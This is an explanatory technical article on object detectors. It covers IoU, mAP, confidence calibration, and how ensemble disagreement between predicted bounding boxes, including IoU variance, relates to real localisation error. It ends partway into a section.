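# Ensembles and box-level uncertainty in object detectors: what IoU variance measures and whether it tracks real error

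## What does an object detector output, and how can it be wrong?

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image and returns a list of them. Each entry has a rectangle showing the object's location (the bounding box), a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, warehouse robots and medical imaging tools all use detectors, and in most of these uses the box guides an action, such as braking a car or closing a gripper.

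An object detector usually gives no margin of error for the boxes it predicts. One remedy is to run several versions of the detector, called an ensemble, on the same image and measure how much their boxes differ. Whether these differences track real error depends first on what a detector outputs and what counts as an error.

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which a truck's door hides part of a person. A detector might return two entries for that area, "truck, 0.96" and "person, 0.85" (illustrative scores), each with the four coordinates of a rectangle. The truck is in plain view, but the network has to place an edge of the person's rectangle where the door hides the outline. The output still gives both rectangles as equally exact coordinates.

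### From thousands of candidates to a short list

Most detectors initially produce far more boxes than the user sees. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conventional output stage of YOLO26, a recent member of the widely used YOLO family, produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. An image in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that researchers usually use to compare detectors, has about seven labelled objects, so many of the candidates mark the same object, a few pixels apart.

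Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces the number of candidate boxes. It moves the box with the highest confidence score to the final list and deletes every remaining box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this until no candidates remain. Among boxes that overlap this much, NMS keeps the one with the highest score, regardless of how well it fits the object.

Detectors produce candidate boxes in one or two stages. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and most of the YOLO family, save time by skipping the proposals and predicting classes and boxes across the whole image at once. Most detectors of both types finish with NMS.

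*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the "detection transformer", which does not use NMS. The network outputs a fixed number of predictions, many more than a typical image has objects, and labels the surplus "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction so that the total mismatch in class and box is as small as possible. The network is penalized for any unpaired prediction that it doesn't label "no object", so it learns to avoid duplicates. YOLO26's default output stage uses the same one-to-one principle and produces at most 300 boxes without NMS, though the model also has a conventional output stage.

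### Overlap, thresholds and the kinds of error

To score a box, researchers compare it with the ground truth, the boxes and labels that human annotators gave the image. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one offset 2 pixels to the right of the other, share an area of 8 by 10, or 80 square pixels. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 square pixels, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.667. If one box is the ground truth, the localisation error of the other, defined as one minus IoU, is 0.333.

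The same shift lowers IoU much less for a large object. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, offset by 2 pixels, have an IoU of 0.961. IoU also depends on the direction of the shift. If the small box moves 2 pixels down as well as 2 pixels right, its IoU drops to 64/136, or 0.47.

At that last figure, the box would count as an error under the most common rule, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, adds a lower cut-off of 0.1, below which a box is effectively on background. It uses the two cut-offs to define six kinds of error.

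| Error | Condition | In the street scene |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced box | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "person" box around the head and shoulders only |
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A box that fits the truck, with the label "bus" |
| Wrong class and misplaced | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | A "bus" box around the truck's cab |
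| Duplicate | Right class and good overlap, but another box already has the match | A second "truck" box on the same truck |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | A "person" box on a shadow |
| Missed object | No box on the object, not even a misplaced or misnamed one | Nothing at all on the person behind the door |

Every row except the last is scored as a false positive, a predicted box that matches no ground-truth object. A misplaced box can count as two errors, because the object under it may go unmatched and be scored as missed. A shift of one pixel can also turn a match into a false positive. A 10-pixel box that is 3 pixels off in one direction has an IoU of 0.54 and counts as a match, but at 4 pixels off its IoU is 0.43 and it becomes a false positive.

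An error's label doesn't always identify which part of the detector caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, traced most of the errors that TIDE labels as misplacement to the classification part of the detector. One plausible cause is that a well-placed box gets a lower score than a worse-placed one, so NMS discards the better box.

Mean average precision (mAP) compresses all of this into one number. For a given class and IoU threshold, the evaluator sorts every prediction in the dataset by confidence and walks down the list. At each confidence level c there are two quantities to compute:

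precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / number of ground-truth objects

Precision and recall count only the predictions with confidence of at least c. Plotting precision against recall as c varies gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for that class. The mean over classes is the mAP. COCO's mAP also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The small box with an IoU of 0.667 counts as correct at the first four thresholds and as a false positive at the other six. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on this measure.

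A single score such as mAP can't show which errors a detector makes, and how much an error matters depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues contrast a tumour detector, where a doctor can correct a loose box by hand as long as the tumour is found, with a robot gripper, which can fumble if the box is slightly misplaced. mAP also includes predictions at every level of confidence, whereas a working system discards those below a chosen cut-off. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Oksuz and colleagues, who argue for judging a deployed detector at that cut-off. Their Faster R-CNN variant, trained on one set of driving images and tested on another, erred on the second set mostly by missing objects.

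Ground-truth annotations can also be missing or misaligned. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four standard datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of objects in COCO's 5,000 validation images rose from 36,781 to 51,487, an increase of 40%. In KITTI, a driving dataset, it rose by 60%, partly because the new count includes regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Misaligned boxes made up 21% of COCO's original annotations by a loose count, and 9.5% when the team counted only larger, clear-cut objects. The ranking of detectors hardly changed, but the effect on single boxes is worse, because a detector that finds an unlabelled pedestrian gets a false positive for it, and some apparent localisation error is the annotator's.

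### What a confidence score covers

In most detectors, a score of 0.95 mainly reflects confidence in the class, not in the box. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, tested how well the score tracks box accuracy, using a standard two-stage detector on COCO. Among candidate boxes that had an IoU above 0.5 with a real object, the correlation between score and IoU was 0.217, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would be none.

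They attribute this to the training objective. Any box above the IoU threshold counts as a positive example, so a box that barely qualifies and a nearly perfect one push the score in the same direction. NMS makes this worse because it ranks boxes by that score. Fewer than half of the objects that had a candidate box with an IoU above 0.9 still had one after NMS. When they trained an extra branch of the network to predict IoU directly, the correlation between predicted and true IoU reached 0.617, which suggests that the image features contain information about box quality that the ordinary score leaves out.

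However, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, found across several datasets that final predictions with confidence below 0.5 generally had a lower average IoU with the ground truth than those above it. This is compatible with the finding of Jiang and colleagues, who looked only at boxes already on an object, because the low-confidence group probably includes many boxes on nothing at all. Confidence helps to filter out bad boxes but is a poor guide to how accurately the edges of decent boxes are placed.

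The score's meaning also depends on the detector's design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that YOLO's confidence combines the probability that an object exists with the expected overlap of the box, and that users cannot separate the two. Some newer detectors train the class score to follow IoU, as *Pixel-level Quality Assessment for Oriented Object Detection* (2025) describes, though most still rely on the class score alone. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) found that DETR gives one prediction per object a meaningful score and pushes the others close to zero, even when their boxes are accurate.

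Calibration is how closely a detector's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. If a detector gives 0.8 confidence to a thousand boxes and about 800 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The standard measure for detectors, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and precision, using a fixed IoU threshold to decide which predictions are correct. A localisation-aware version compares confidence with precision multiplied by IoU, so loose boxes lower the value that confidence should match.

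Neither measure deals well with missed objects, which have no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Park and colleagues show that a detector can therefore get a very low calibration error by throwing away nearly all its predictions.

Poor calibration is easy to repair after training. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu et al. (2024) fitted a simple rising curve (isotonic regression) from stated to observed confidence. On COCO, this gave a D-ECE more than 7 points lower than that of a leading method that builds calibration into training. But the repaired score only gives the share of boxes in a group that pass. It doesn't show which side of the half-hidden person's box is off, or by how much.

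### Two kinds of uncertainty, and several predictions for one image

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model, which enough data would remove. Uncertainty about the person's hidden edge is aleatoric because more training images won't show where the edge is behind the truck door. If the training set had no trucks of that type, uncertainty about the truck's outline would be epistemic.

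Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both have to be estimated, and the estimates behave roughly as the definitions suggest. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimated both for the YOLOv8 family. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 in the smallest model to 0.24 in the largest, while the aleatoric estimate depended mostly on the dataset. The two estimates were almost uncorrelated. Aleatoric uncertainty was negatively correlated with IoU, with coefficients of about −0.3 to −0.7.

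Researchers disagree about whether aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty matters more for a single box. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) argue that aleatoric uncertainty matters more, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models improve, while occlusion and distance still make individual boxes hard to predict. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty by training the network to output a variance for each box coordinate. If they are right, ensembles are less useful for judging single boxes, because they mainly reveal epistemic uncertainty.

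An ensemble needs more than one prediction for the same image. The most direct way to get them is to train a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the same network trained from different random starts, and run every copy. With N copies, training and inference each take N times as much compute, as Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. Saving copies of one model at different points of a single training run avoids the extra training, but the copies may be too similar.

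Monte Carlo dropout uses only one model. During training, dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the image through the network, for example, ten times, each time with different parts switched off. This takes only the memory of one model, but the running time grows with the number of passes. Ordinary dropout works less well in the convolutional layers that most detectors contain, so variants drop whole patches of the internal feature maps or entire blocks of layers.

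Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered versions of an image. YOLOv5's standard recipe, which *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) used, combines horizontal flips with three image scales (full size, 0.83 and 0.67) and pools the boxes before NMS. Measuring spread requires mapping the boxes back to the original image and comparing them instead of pooling them. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the method easy to apply because it needs no new data or changes to the model, but lists how different alterations affect the resulting uncertainty as an open question. Most recipes alter the whole image, but *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) alters individual objects.

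These methods are not interchangeable. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which covers the related task of labelling images pixel by pixel, distinguishes dropout, which perturbs the model's weights, from augmentation, which tests whether the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. A detector's output could therefore be stable under one method but vary widely under the other.

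Suppose we have five predictions for the street scene. The five boxes for the person behind the door put the hidden edge in five different places, while the five boxes for the truck almost coincide. Does this mean the detector is wrong about the person and right about the truck?

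## How is disagreement between boxes computed?

The five boxes for the half-hidden person are more scattered than the five for the truck, but a system needs a number to act on that difference. Getting that number takes four steps: running every ensemble member on the image, grouping the boxes that seem to show the same object, merging each group into one box, and computing the spread within each group.

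Each ensemble member returns its own list of boxes, usually after applying its own NMS and confidence cut-off. The lists have no shared order and often differ in length, so the third box may be the truck in one list and the person in another. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply Monte Carlo dropout to object detection, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. In one of their example images, a single pass gave 9 boxes and 42 passes gave 393, which they then had to sort into groups.

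### Grouping the boxes

The most common method is sequential clustering, also known as the basic sequential algorithmic scheme (BSAS). It pools the boxes from all ensemble members and goes through them one by one. A box joins an existing group if its IoU with that group exceeds a set threshold, and usually the class labels must also match. Otherwise the box starts a new group.

Yang and colleagues start with the most confident boxes and group them with others using an IoU threshold of 0.7. Miller and colleagues settled on 0.95 in 2017 because a threshold of 0.8 often grouped boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes. Such a strict threshold splits one object's boxes into several groups, but they accepted this because a later stage can join groups more easily than it can separate wrongly joined boxes. This splitting can understate the spread. For example, a 100-pixel square shifted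 by 3 pixels has an IoU of 0.94 with the original, so the two boxes land in different groups and neither group's spread includes the difference between them.

The grouping can also depend on the order in which the program processes the boxes. Suppose three members with equal confidence place 10-by-10-pixel boxes on one object, at horizontal offsets of −2, 0 and +2 pixels. The program compares each new box with the average box of the existing group, using an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the two outer boxes come first, their IoU of 0.43 puts them in separate groups, and the middle box can join only one of them. In any other order, all three end up in the same group.

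One-to-one matching takes one member's boxes at a time. The program scores each pairing of a new box with an existing group, for example as one minus their IoU, and the Hungarian method finds the assignment with the lowest total score. No group can receive two boxes from the same member, which helps when two people stand close together. But the basic method requires no minimum overlap, so if a member misses the truck and reports a false "truck" elsewhere, the false box may go into the real truck's group because no other group is free.

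Other methods look for dense clusters of boxes or fit a mixture of bell curves to their coordinates. *Sampling-based Uncertainty Estimation for an Instance Segmentation Network* (2023) describes one of each kind.

### How much the grouping method matters

*Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compares four methods for grouping boxes: plain sequential clustering, sequential clustering with at most one box per pass in each group, the Hungarian method, and HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters. A one-stage detector ran 20 times per image with dropout switched on. The test data were 4,952 images with classes from training, 918 everyday images with none of those classes, and 2,899 underwater images.

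The main measure, uncertainty error, is the average of the share of correct detections that an uncertainty cut-off rejects and the share of wrong detections that it accepts. At the best cut-off, the choice of method changed this error by up to 3.3 percentage points, and mAP by up to 5.3 points. Across all images, plain sequential clustering with an IoU threshold of 0.95 and matching labels had the lowest error, 17.5%, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary detector.

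On familiar classes alone, the Hungarian method had a lower error than sequential clustering (20.1% against 21.6%). Miller and colleagues attribute this to sequential clustering wrongly grouping boxes from the same pass, which raised the uncertainty of correct detections. Yang and colleagues, however, tried limiting each group to one box per member in their DETR-based ensemble and dropped the limit. When one member detected the same object twice, the surplus box formed its own group and became a false positive. The better rule probably depends on how often a detector produces duplicates.

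The 2018 error figures probably reflect class labels more than boxes, because the ordinary detector in the comparison ran only once and so had no spread of boxes to measure. To assess the boxes, the team plotted the coordinate variance of accurate detections (IoU of at least 0.7 with a real object) and inaccurate ones (at most 0.3). Many accurate detections had high variance when grouped with the Hungarian method or HDBSCAN, because neither method has an IoU threshold and one stray box can inflate a group's spread.

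With sequential clustering, accurate detections had low variance, but so did some inaccurate ones. This is partly because the clustering threshold keeps very different boxes out of the same group, whether or not they are accurate. Average variance was still visibly higher for inaccurate detections, so it contained some information about error.

*Benchmarking Sampling-based Probabilistic Object Detectors* (Miller, Sunderhauf and Zhang, 2019) introduced a merging strategy for one-stage detectors that performs about as well as established strategies and has only one parameter to set.

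### Merging a group into one box

The simplest merged box is the average of the group's coordinates. Weighted boxes fusion, which Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, introduced to make ensembles more accurate, gives confident boxes more weight. It also does the grouping. Starting with the most confident box, the program compares each box with the merged boxes it has built so far and adds it to one that it overlaps by more than a threshold, for which 0.55 worked well. It then recalculates that merged box before moving on. Each coordinate x of the merged box is

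x = (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_T x_T) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)

where T is the number of boxes in the group and c₁ to c_T are their confidence scores. With two detectors that scored 51.3 and 52.1 mAP on COCO, fusion reached 53.4, compared with 52.7 when NMS combined the boxes.

NMS is unsuitable for measuring disagreement because it deletes the overlapping boxes whose spread we want to measure, whereas fusion keeps them in the group. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (Akola and Franchi, 2023) merged the same three-member ensemble both ways. On BDD100K, a driving dataset, the calibration error was 0.105 with fusion and 0.227 with NMS. Fusion may not account for the whole difference, because the fusion run also discarded boxes with scores of 0.20 or less.

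Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2021), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection*, got better results by keeping the most confident box in each group than by averaging the boxes. *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* reports that weighting boxes by their estimated variance was not significantly better than weighting them by confidence, and that the method of estimating uncertainty significantly affected the result.

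### Four measures of spread

For a group of N boxes, let bⱼ be the box from member j, written as the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges. Let b̄ be the merged box, which here is the plain average of the N boxes. Four quantities are easy to confuse.

**Coordinate covariance** measures spread in pixels:

C = (1/N) Σⱼ (bⱼ − b̄)(bⱼ − b̄)ᵀ

C is a four-by-four matrix with the variance of each edge on its diagonal and the covariances between edges elsewhere. The covariance between the left and right edges is positive when the members agree on an object's width but not its position, and negative when they agree on its centre but not its width. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

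**Average pairwise IoU** compares the members directly:

P = average of IoU(bᵢ, bⱼ) over all pairs of members

Box disagreement is 1 − P.

**Average IoU with the merged box** compares each member with the group's average:

M = (1/N) Σⱼ IoU(bⱼ, b̄)

**IoU variance**, in the version used here, is the variance of those same IoU values:

V = (1/N) Σⱼ (IoU(bⱼ, b̄) − M)²

Most studies compute disagreement from the box coordinates. Miller and colleagues (2018) use total variance. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (2024), which tests detectors that find stickers on laptops, uses the same measure. Akola and Franchi report a variance for each coordinate. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* uses the variance of box parameters across altered images. Yang and colleagues compute the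 full covariance matrix and give more weight to confident boxes.

In *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a single network to output variances and show that their sum, the total variance, is the lowest expected squared error that any one predicted box can achieve. For an ensemble, this holds only if the members' spread matches the real distribution of possible boxes.

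The laptop study adds a measure called prediction surface, based on the area that each corner's positions cover across the predictions. This measure misses disagreement when boxes differ only sideways, because each corner's positions then lie on a straight line and cover no area.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) computes a consensus score for unlabelled images from pairwise IoU. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean and standard deviation of the boxes' IoU with the merged box. This standard deviation is the square root of an IoU variance.

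"IoU variance" has no settled meaning, and different versions give different values for the same boxes. For the three boxes at −2, 0 and +2 pixels, V is 0.025. Heidecker and colleagues divide by N − 1 instead of N, which would give 0.037. The variance of the three pairwise IoUs is 0.013. Lyu and colleagues use the most confident box as the merged box. If that is the box at −2, the variance is 0.055.

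### Why IoU variance needs the mean beside it

The middle of the three boxes coincides with the average box, so its IoU with the average is 1. Each outer box is 2 pixels off and has an IoU of 0.667. The mean IoU is 0.778 and the variance is about 0.025.

Removing the middle box leaves the average box where it was, and the two remaining boxes each have an IoU of 0.667 with it. The mean IoU is therefore 0.667 and the variance is zero, the same variance as if the members agreed perfectly.

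| Boxes in the group | Total variance (square pixels) | Average pairwise IoU | Average IoU with merged box | Variance of those IoUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical boxes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10-pixel squares at −2, 0, +2 | 5.33 | 0.587 | 0.778 | 0.025 |
| 10-pixel squares at −2, +2 | 8 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 100-pixel squares at −2, 0, +2 | 5.33 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.0003 |

Removing the middle box makes the remaining members disagree more on average, so total variance rises and both IoU averages fall. IoU variance, however, drops to zero because it measures whether the members are equally far from the merged box, not how far away they are. It is zero for any two boxes of equal size, however far apart, and for larger ensembles that split evenly between two such boxes. IoU variance is therefore particularly unsuitable for two-member ensembles.

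A low IoU variance means agreement only if the mean IoU is also high, so any system that reports the variance should also report the mean. Heidecker and colleagues' results fit this. They searched for the ten measures that best helped a decision tree sort detections into correct ones and several kinds of error. They selected both the mean IoU and its standard deviation when they added measures one at a time, but kept the mean and dropped the standard deviation when they started with all the measures and removed the least useful.

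### Box size and the matching threshold

A 4-pixel shift leaves an IoU of 0.92 for a 100-pixel square but only 0.43 for a 10-pixel one. In the table, multiplying the box width and height by ten leaves total variance unchanged but reduces IoU variance by a factor of about 70. A cut-off on IoU variance will therefore flag small objects more often than large ones for the same shift. A cut-off on total variance will flag large objects more often if their edges vary by more pixels.

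Heidecker and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each edge's position by the size of the average box. By their formula, the left edges at −2, 0 and +2 have a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which is 20% of the small box's width and 2% of the large one's. Whether 2 pixels should count for less on a large box depends on the application. A robot gripper, for example, may need the same clearance around objects of any size.

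Box size can also make disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it is. Localisation error uses IoU too, so if ensemble members differ by about 2 pixels and miss the true edges by about 2 pixels on every object, small boxes will have both high disagreement and high error. Disagreement and error will then correlate across the dataset, even though disagreement contains no information beyond the size of the box.

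Lyu and colleagues got better scores by setting the covariance in proportion to the merged box's width and height than by computing it from the boxes. They used probability-based detection quality (PDQ), a benchmark score that is higher when the spread around each box is well judged. With two detectors and only three dropout passes, the computed covariances may have been too noisy.

The matching threshold limits how large the variance can get. If every IoU in a group lies between a threshold t and 1, the largest possible variance is (1 − t)²/4, which occurs when half the values equal t and half equal 1. This limit is 0.0625 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.0225 at 0.7, and about 0.0006 at 0.95. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N raises these limits, and doubles them for two boxes. An alarm set at a variance of 0.03 would never go off in a system that matches at 0.7. Variances from different studies can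 be compared only if the studies used the same threshold.

Boxes that fail the threshold start their own groups, so strong disagreement about one object may show up as two objects, each found by only some of the ensemble members.

### Members that return no box

All four measures use only the boxes that members return. If only one of five members returns a box for the person behind the door, the merged box is identical to that box. The IoU between them is 1 and the variance is zero, so the least supported detection in the image looks like the most certain one.

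Larger ensembles have more of these weakly supported groups. When Heidecker and colleagues increased the number of dropout passes per image from 10 to 100 on COCO, missed objects fell from 6,441 to 5,926, but false positives rose from 37,675 to 42,935.

One remedy is to count a missing box as an IoU of zero. Manoharan and colleagues do this for altered copies of an image, and also set any IoU below 0.5 to zero. Suppose an image has one object, and two of five copies yield boxes with an IoU of 0.9 with each other, while the other three yield nothing. Only two of the 20 ordered pairs of copies have a match, so the score is (0.9 + 0.9)/20, or 0.09. The low score correctly indicates a problem, but not whether the boxes are loose or missing. With small boxes, one more pixel of shift can also drop a pair's score from just above 0.5 to zero.

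The alternative is to leave the spread alone and lower the confidence score. Solovyev and colleagues multiply the merged box's confidence by the share of models that found the object:

adjusted confidence = confidence × min(T, N) / N

T is again the number of boxes in the group, and N is the number of models. The minimum keeps the factor at 1 or below when a model contributes two boxes. If two of five models detect the person, each with a confidence of 0.85, the adjusted score is 0.34.

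Yang and colleagues scale the highest confidence in the group by the same factor. On the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, this gave a calibration error (D-ECE) of 10.4. The error was 13.4 for the highest confidence without scaling, 14.1 for the average confidence and 11.8 for the detector without an ensemble.

Scaling works well when most weakly supported groups are false alarms, but it also lowers the score of a real person whom only two members found. A system with a confidence cut-off of 0.5 would drop that person from the output. Where missing someone is dangerous, it is safer to record the number of members that found the object as a separate value.

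A stricter option is to discard small groups. Miller and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 42 passes. Requiring at least three boxes per group slightly reduced how many unknown objects the detector mistook for known ones at a given accuracy, but also lowered the best accuracy the detector could reach. With a minimum of ten, the detector sometimes did worse than the ordinary version without dropout sampling. Miller and colleagues recommend a low minimum or none.

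If every ensemble member misses the person, there are no boxes to merge or compare, and the output is the same as for an empty street.

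## What does disagreement between boxes measure?

When every member of an ensemble misses an object, there is no spread to compute. Spread can also be uninformative when every member finds the object. Suppose the true box is a 10-by-10-pixel square, and five members all place a 10-by-10 box 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes' average pairwise IoU is 1, and every measure of spread is zero. But each box's intersection with the true box is 50 square pixels and their union is 150, so the IoU is 0.33. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the merged box is a false positive.

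Disagreement measures how much the members' predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the ground truth. An error that all members share doesn't change those differences, so no formula for spread can detect it.

### Bias, variance and label noise

How much of the error is shared can be worked out for a single edge of a box. Let q be the position where one trained model puts the edge, and m the average position over all the models that the same training procedure could have produced. Let y be the position that one annotator marks, and y* the average over all annotators who might have labelled the image. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, set out the standard split of the expected squared error, which Geman and colleagues derived in 1992:

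E(q − y)² = E(y − y*)² + (m − y*)² + E(q − m)²

The terms on the right are the label noise, the squared bias and the variance between models. As an example with made-up numbers, consider the hidden edge of the person behind the truck door. Annotators' marks scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so the label noise is 9. The models place the edge 4 pixels too far left on average, so the squared bias is 16. Single models scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, so the variance is 4. The expected squared error is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29, or a typical error of about 5.4 pixels, while the ensemble's scatter is about 2 pixels.

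Disagreement estimates only the variance, and small ensembles underestimate it if the spread formula divides by the number of members N. With independent members, the result is on average (N − 1)/N of the true variance, which is 80% for five members and 50% for two. Wood and colleagues note that the randomness in the formula can come from the training data or from anything else that varies in training, such as the network's random starting weights. If members differ only in their starting weights, their disagreement measures the effect of those weights but not how the boxes would change with different training images, because all the members learned from the same set.

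Merging makes the problem worse because it removes most of the variance, which is the part of the error that disagreement measures. Averaging five independent members cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8 but leaves bias and label noise unchanged, so the merged edge has an expected squared error of 25.8.

Epistemic uncertainty can appear as bias as well as variance, so an ensemble can miss it. If the training set had no trucks of a certain type, more data would fix the resulting errors, so they are epistemic by Kendall and Gal's definition. But if every member cuts the truck short at the same place, the error is bias and the members don't disagree. Aleatoric uncertainty can also contribute to disagreement, not just to label noise. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) points out that a poor-quality scan is both ambiguous and different from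 the training scans, and members may react to that difference in different ways.

### The ambiguity decomposition

The split above describes averages over all possible models. A second identity holds exactly for any given ensemble and any single object, whether or not the members are independent. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the spread of an ensemble's outputs its ambiguity and showed that

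(q̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²

where qᵢ is the prediction of member i and q̄ is the average prediction. In words, the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. To derive it, write each member's error as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average add up to zero.

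Two members are enough to see the consequences:

| Edge errors of the two members (pixels) | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the averaged edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| +4 and +4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 and +8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

The first and last pairs have the same spread, but averaging gives a perfect edge for one and an edge 4 pixels off for the other. The last two pairs have the same final error, but one has a spread of 0 and the other 16. So for a single object, the spread gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the merged edge's error. Summing the identity over all four edges extends it to whole boxes, with total variance as the spread.

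The first row also shows why people who build ensembles for accuracy look for disagreement. "We want the networks to disagree!" Krogh and Vedelsby write, because at a given level of individual error, more spread means that more of the error cancels. An engineer who uses spread as a warning takes more of it as a sign of larger error. Both can be right, because the engineer compares different objects, and the members' individual errors vary from one object to another.

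The members' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread, because the merged box's squared error can't be negative. A wide spread therefore proves that some members are wrong, but not that the merged box is. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that a narrow spread proves nothing about error. They noted that a strongly biased ensemble tends to have a small spread, because its networks have learned very similar functions and agree even on inputs far from the training data.

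The identity doesn't carry over to IoU. Wood and colleagues stress that it needs squared error and an averaged prediction, so it also fails for a system that keeps the most confident box in each group. A weaker guarantee holds if disagreement and localisation error are both measured as one minus IoU. This measure satisfies the triangle inequality, so the disagreement between two boxes is at most the sum of their localisation errors. The members' average localisation error is therefore at least half their average disagreement. If the average pairwise IoU is 0.6, the average disagreement is 0.4 and the members' average IoU with the true box can't exceed 0.8. The five coinciding boxes at the start have a localisation error of 0.67, but because they don't disagree, the guarantee is only that their error is at least zero.

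### Why disagreement can still follow error

Disagreement can still be useful for ranking objects, because whatever makes an object hard, such as a hidden edge or an unusual shape, often raises bias, label noise and variance together. Variance then works as a proxy for the total. The table gives illustrative values, in square pixels, for one edge of each of three objects.

| Object | Label noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
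|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in plain view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Person behind the door | 9 | 16 | 4 | 29 |
| Unfamiliar truck that all members cut short | 1 | 100 | 1 | 102 |

In a dataset with only the first two kinds of object, disagreement would rank the errors correctly, though it would understate the larger one. Adding a few objects of the third kind would hardly change the correlation across the dataset, but their boxes have the largest errors and disagree as little as those for the truck in plain view. Disagreement can therefore correlate well with error on average and still fail to flag the detector's largest errors.

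Krogh and Vedelsby gave a reason to expect some correlation between error and spread. Training pulls all members towards the right answer on the training examples, so both error and spread are small there, and a large spread can only appear some distance from those examples. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found the correlation "quite strong, although not perfect". They then repeatedly added to the training set whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most, and the error fell faster than with examples picked at random. This is decent evidence that spread identifies inputs the networks can learn from, at least for a function of one variable with noise-free labels. Such a function has none of the ambiguous edges that cause problems for a detector.

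### When agreement equals accuracy

Agreement between members would directly measure their accuracy if, for a given image, the true box had the same distribution as a newly trained member's box. The average IoU between a member's box and the true box would then equal the average IoU between two members' boxes.

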